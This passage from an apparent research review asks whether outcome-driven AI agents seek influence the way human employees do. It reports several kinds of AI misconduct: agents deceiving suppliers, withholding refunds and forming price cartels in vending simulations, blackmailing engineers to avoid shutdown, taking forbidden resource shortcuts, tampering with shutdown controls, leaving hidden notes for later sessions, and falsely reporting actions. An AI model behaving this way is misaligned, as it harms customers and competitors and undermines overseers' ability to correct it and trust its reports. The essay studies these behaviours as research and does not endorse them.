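An employee who can get another job has to be paid enough to stay, and a chief executive who would be hard to replace can ask for more. An AI agent can't resign, and its developer can run another copy. The agent therefore lacks a common source of human bargaining power, which slightly weakens the inference.

Two things work against this. First, an AI agent that did want something might have no way to get it except through influence, like Milgrom's employees who can't easily change jobs. Second, a customer can become dependent on an AI agent even if the agent never sought this. Kolt notes that shutting an agent down may be costly if it is doing high-stakes work. A hospital that has reorganized its records around one system depends on it much as the firm whose CEO built a business that nobody else could run depends on that CEO, although nobody planned the hospital's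 dependence.

Standard agency models usually leave out the laws and social norms that restrain people. An official who takes over a colleague's files may face a reprimand, and an executive who bribes a regulator may go to prison. Kolt doubts that fines, imprisonment or a bad reputation would deter AI agents, because they don't by default value money, freedom or what others think of them. People and companies also have legal identities that let courts and business partners hold them to account for past behavior. Hadfield and Koh point out that the equivalent for AI agents still has to be built.

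The managers and officials in the human record acted under these restraints. If rewards for results push people toward influence at all, the same rewards could push an agent further when it has nothing to fear from the law or its colleagues. However, developers have money and reputations to lose, and they can build a penalty into the score. In the permissions example, a checker that caught three requests in ten was enough to remove the gain from asking. Many laws would need a higher detection rate to deter a person who stood to gain a great deal.

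## What AI agents trained or told to get results have done

A developer can make an AI agent pursue a result by training it with a reward or by putting the goal in its instructions. Only training changes the model's parameters. If an agent lies to a supplier because its instructions tell it to maximize profit, it may be drawing on text about salespeople, and we learn little about what a reward would have taught it. To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training.

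### A vending machine and a year to make money

The best-known business tests come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put an AI agent in charge of a simulated vending machine, mainly to see whether it could stay coherent over a long task. In the second version, according to TechFeed, the agent gets $500 and a simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The published score averages five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

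Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, BusinessDay reported. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. Claude World, a fan site, describes some of the model's methods. Claude told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, although it had ordered from others, and got a 40 percent discount. It also invented quotes from rival suppliers and left customers' refunds unpaid. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing agreement.

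Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models, and that the company found none of the deception it had seen in them. Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested soon afterwards, behaved more like the earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

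Misconduct didn't reliably help agents win. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5. In a later round, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs and broke 11 truces. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds and breaking only two truces.

As in Suleyman's retail test, a large balance is not evidence that an agent would gather money for any other purpose. An agent that invents quotes and leaves refunds unpaid raises its balance but gains no lasting market position. However, Andon Labs reports that some earlier Claude models used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, and that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could do the same. That kind of control could last for the rest of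 the simulated year, and companies protect their markets in similar ways.

The instructions probably explain part of this conduct. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, the prompt for one Arena test included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. But the instructions can't easily explain why models behaved so differently on the same test, so how the companies built them must matter too. Andon Labs suspects that some training environments reward bad behavior, but its tests can't confirm this because it didn't train the models.

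Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation, since bluffing about a rival's quote is common in stories and advice about business. Fable 5 considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization," which sounds like something a human executive would write. The models also often recognized that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

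Researchers have since built similar tests for online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that these tests score an agent mainly by its accumulated economic outcome, so training on them would reward size.

### Training agents to set prices

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly set prices and each could see what the other had charged. On their scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is what a monopolist would charge. The main model, Qwen3-0.6B, started at about 13, a price so high that it sold very little and earned about an eighth of the competitive profit.

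Tran and Yu trained copies of the model against different rivals. They then paired each trained copy with itself, cloned the market, and forced one side to cut its price by 10 percent in the clone. They compared the two markets to see how the other side reacted. The table shows the first training run for each condition.

| Training rival | Did a price get credit for later profits? | Price afterwards | Reaction to a price cut |
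|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Yes | 0.06 | None |
| A firm that copies its last price | Yes | 1.17 | None |
| A firm that undercuts it | Yes | 1.16 | Matches the cut |
| A firm that undercuts it | No | 0.05 | Almost none |

The models in the second and third rows charge nearly the same price, but only the one in the third row responds to a price cut, and such responses are what hold a cartel together. Even that result was unreliable, since only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting firm produced models that punished cuts enough to make a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

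The last two rows support the point that training strengthens a choice only if the benefit arrives in time for the algorithm to count it. The model faced the same rival in both cases, but it learned to match price cuts and keep prices high only when the algorithm credited each price with later profits as well as the current one.

The models also never learned to start a price war, which would have deterred the undercutting firm and paid off in the end. They rarely tried one, so training had few attempts to reinforce. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced one.

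Imitation is unlikely to explain these results, because the model ignored its rivals before training. The agents learned a way of responding to prices, but they accumulated no resources that they could use to get more.

Tran and Yu also tested models that they prompted but didn't train. Only one of nine punished price cuts. Others reached cartel-like prices through crude habits, such as anchoring on particular numbers. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never waged one, so Opus 4.8's frequent threats of a price war against its rivals in Vending-Bench aren't enough to show that it had a strategy.

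Other experiments suggest that collusion between prompted agents is easily disrupted. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36 percent, but five raised them by only 3 percent. Developers may be able to make collusion steadier without training the model. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly rewrote agents' prompts to increase profit. The agents' pricing became more stable and each came closer to a monopolist's profit, although their total profit didn't change significantly.

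### Messages that win customers, votes and clicks

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on what an audience preferred. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by another AI model each picked the one they liked better. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winners. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Training on the winners is simpler than most reinforcement learning, but it also strengthens whatever came before a good result.

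The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training in the variant with comments.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
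| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Since El and Zou compared each model with its untrained version, the training is the likely cause. But most of the increases were small, and they didn't always come with better results. In the variant without comments, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent of pitches, but the trained model beat the untrained one only 50.08 percent of the time.

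The models were rewarded for winning an evaluator's good opinion, as the Chinese graduates were, and they adapted to the evaluator. They had no way to gather influence, because each task ended when the audience chose. They may also have moved toward a familiar style of writing, and a model that learns to sound more like an advertisement could also start to exaggerate like one. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Training another copy on the losing messages would help show whether the audience was rewarding such claims or the model had picked them up with the style.

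### Following one model through its training

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published a test called InstrumentalEval to find out whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, meaning goals that help with many others, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Researchers can't answer this question by comparing finished models, because the models also differ in size, data and the other choices their developers made.

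*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the test to successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally, with reinforcement learning, to solve problems whose answers a program can check. The test has 76 tasks, and another AI model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

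After the imitation stage, 19 of the 76 answers did. The number rose to 29 after the preference stage and to 35 early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 9 by the end. For a larger model from the same family, the number fell from 27 before the last two stages to 17 after them. The final decline is a more solid finding than the rise, because most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of answers at the peak, compared with 88 percent at the end.

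Even the decline may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test. They cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and this model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the later versions reasoned longer, the judge may have seen less of what they would have proposed. The test also covers only what a model writes about a scenario, and some scenarios practically invite scheming, such as one that asks for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice."

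Still, the result counts against the idea that any training on outcomes makes a model seek influence. It fits the permissions example, since extra resources wouldn't help a model solve a math problem. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained on long tasks in which resources were useful.

### Whether learned conduct spreads

AI agents readily learn to game a measure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reproduced this behavior in simple test environments and attributed it more to capable models optimizing a stand-in for the real goal than to any particular choice in training. An agent that games a measure usually gains only a better score, like the English ambulance services that altered response times.

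Cheating in training would matter more if it led to other misconduct. In 2025 Anthropic reported wider misconduct in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as highly generalizable. In such cases the misconduct follows the training, so an instruction to maximize something doesn't fully explain it. Imitation could still be part of the cause, because people who cheat in stories tend to do other bad things as well. But a model could become less honest without becoming more inclined to gather resources or authority.

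In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They came to favor the explanation that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when the models had to act on their own, they relied on what they had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They also considered that training might have rewarded such conduct by accident, or that a habit might have carried over from other training tasks.

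Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Conduct also improved during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if the rewards were causing the problem. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning also included tasks that rewarded harmless behavior, so we can't infer from the improvement what rewards for results would do by themselves.

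In the same experiments, good conduct didn't always spread either. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, but this training, which closely resembled the test, didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and did better in the audits.

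Training therefore seems to carry over to new situations more when it teaches a model reasons or a character along with the actions. A score for results provides no reasons, so we might expect a habit of gathering influence to stay close to the tasks that rewarded it, as the price wars mostly did. Anthropic's cheating study is evidence against this. Perhaps cheating, unlike setting a price, affects how a model sees its own character. If so, a habit of asking for permissions might spread only if the model regarded it as wrongdoing.

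### Budgets, shutdown controls and hidden notes

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the closest tests of the organizational patterns. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent whose team was short of cloud credits could move some from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks included using a more privileged account to get computing time, tampering with shutdown controls, and leaving hidden notes for the agent's future sessions. The researchers varied the rules and the stakes, and ran each combination three times per model.

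The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, although it had lied to suppliers and organized a cartel in Vending-Bench. This time nobody had told it to do whatever it took, which suggests that instructions and setting can matter a great deal.

Whether the models needed the shortcut made the biggest difference. When the official route was open and the shortcut was forbidden, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. They took it in 37 when the researchers blocked the official route. Calling the task critical had no effect. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, the models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. This is what one would expect from agents that treat resources as a means to finish a job, and there is no sign of the liking for control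 that people showed in the card game.

Budget growth in human organizations therefore has a partial counterpart in AI agents. In one run, GLM-5.1 found its team 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team, where Niskanen's official would have taken more. GPT-5.5, facing the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. None of the tasks tested whether an agent would build up a reserve for later work.

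The evidence on entrenchment is weaker. In a version of the task that permitted it, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed controls that would have ended a model-training run, then reported that it hadn't. It was protecting the run rather than its own position. Shleifer and Vishny's chief executives keep their posts by making themselves costly to replace, and an agent doesn't do that by delaying a shutdown. Fable 5's plan to make a competitor dependent is closer to their method, but the competitor wasn't the agent's principal.

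Hidden notes, the most direct test of whether an agent will try to keep something past the end of its session, were rare. The notes, the privileged account and two other tasks together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. Agents sometimes withhold information from the people they work for, and Anthropic has described simulated deployments in which agents altered records or mislabeled transcripts. But these experiments tested finished models, so they don't show that reinforcement learning on results caused the behavior.

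None of these studies measured an AI counterpart to talent hoarding. A test would need an AI agent that supervises other agents and is scored on their combined output. Another team would ask for the supervisor's most capable subordinate, and the researchers would check whether the supervisor forwarded the request and whether training on the team's score had made it less likely to do so.
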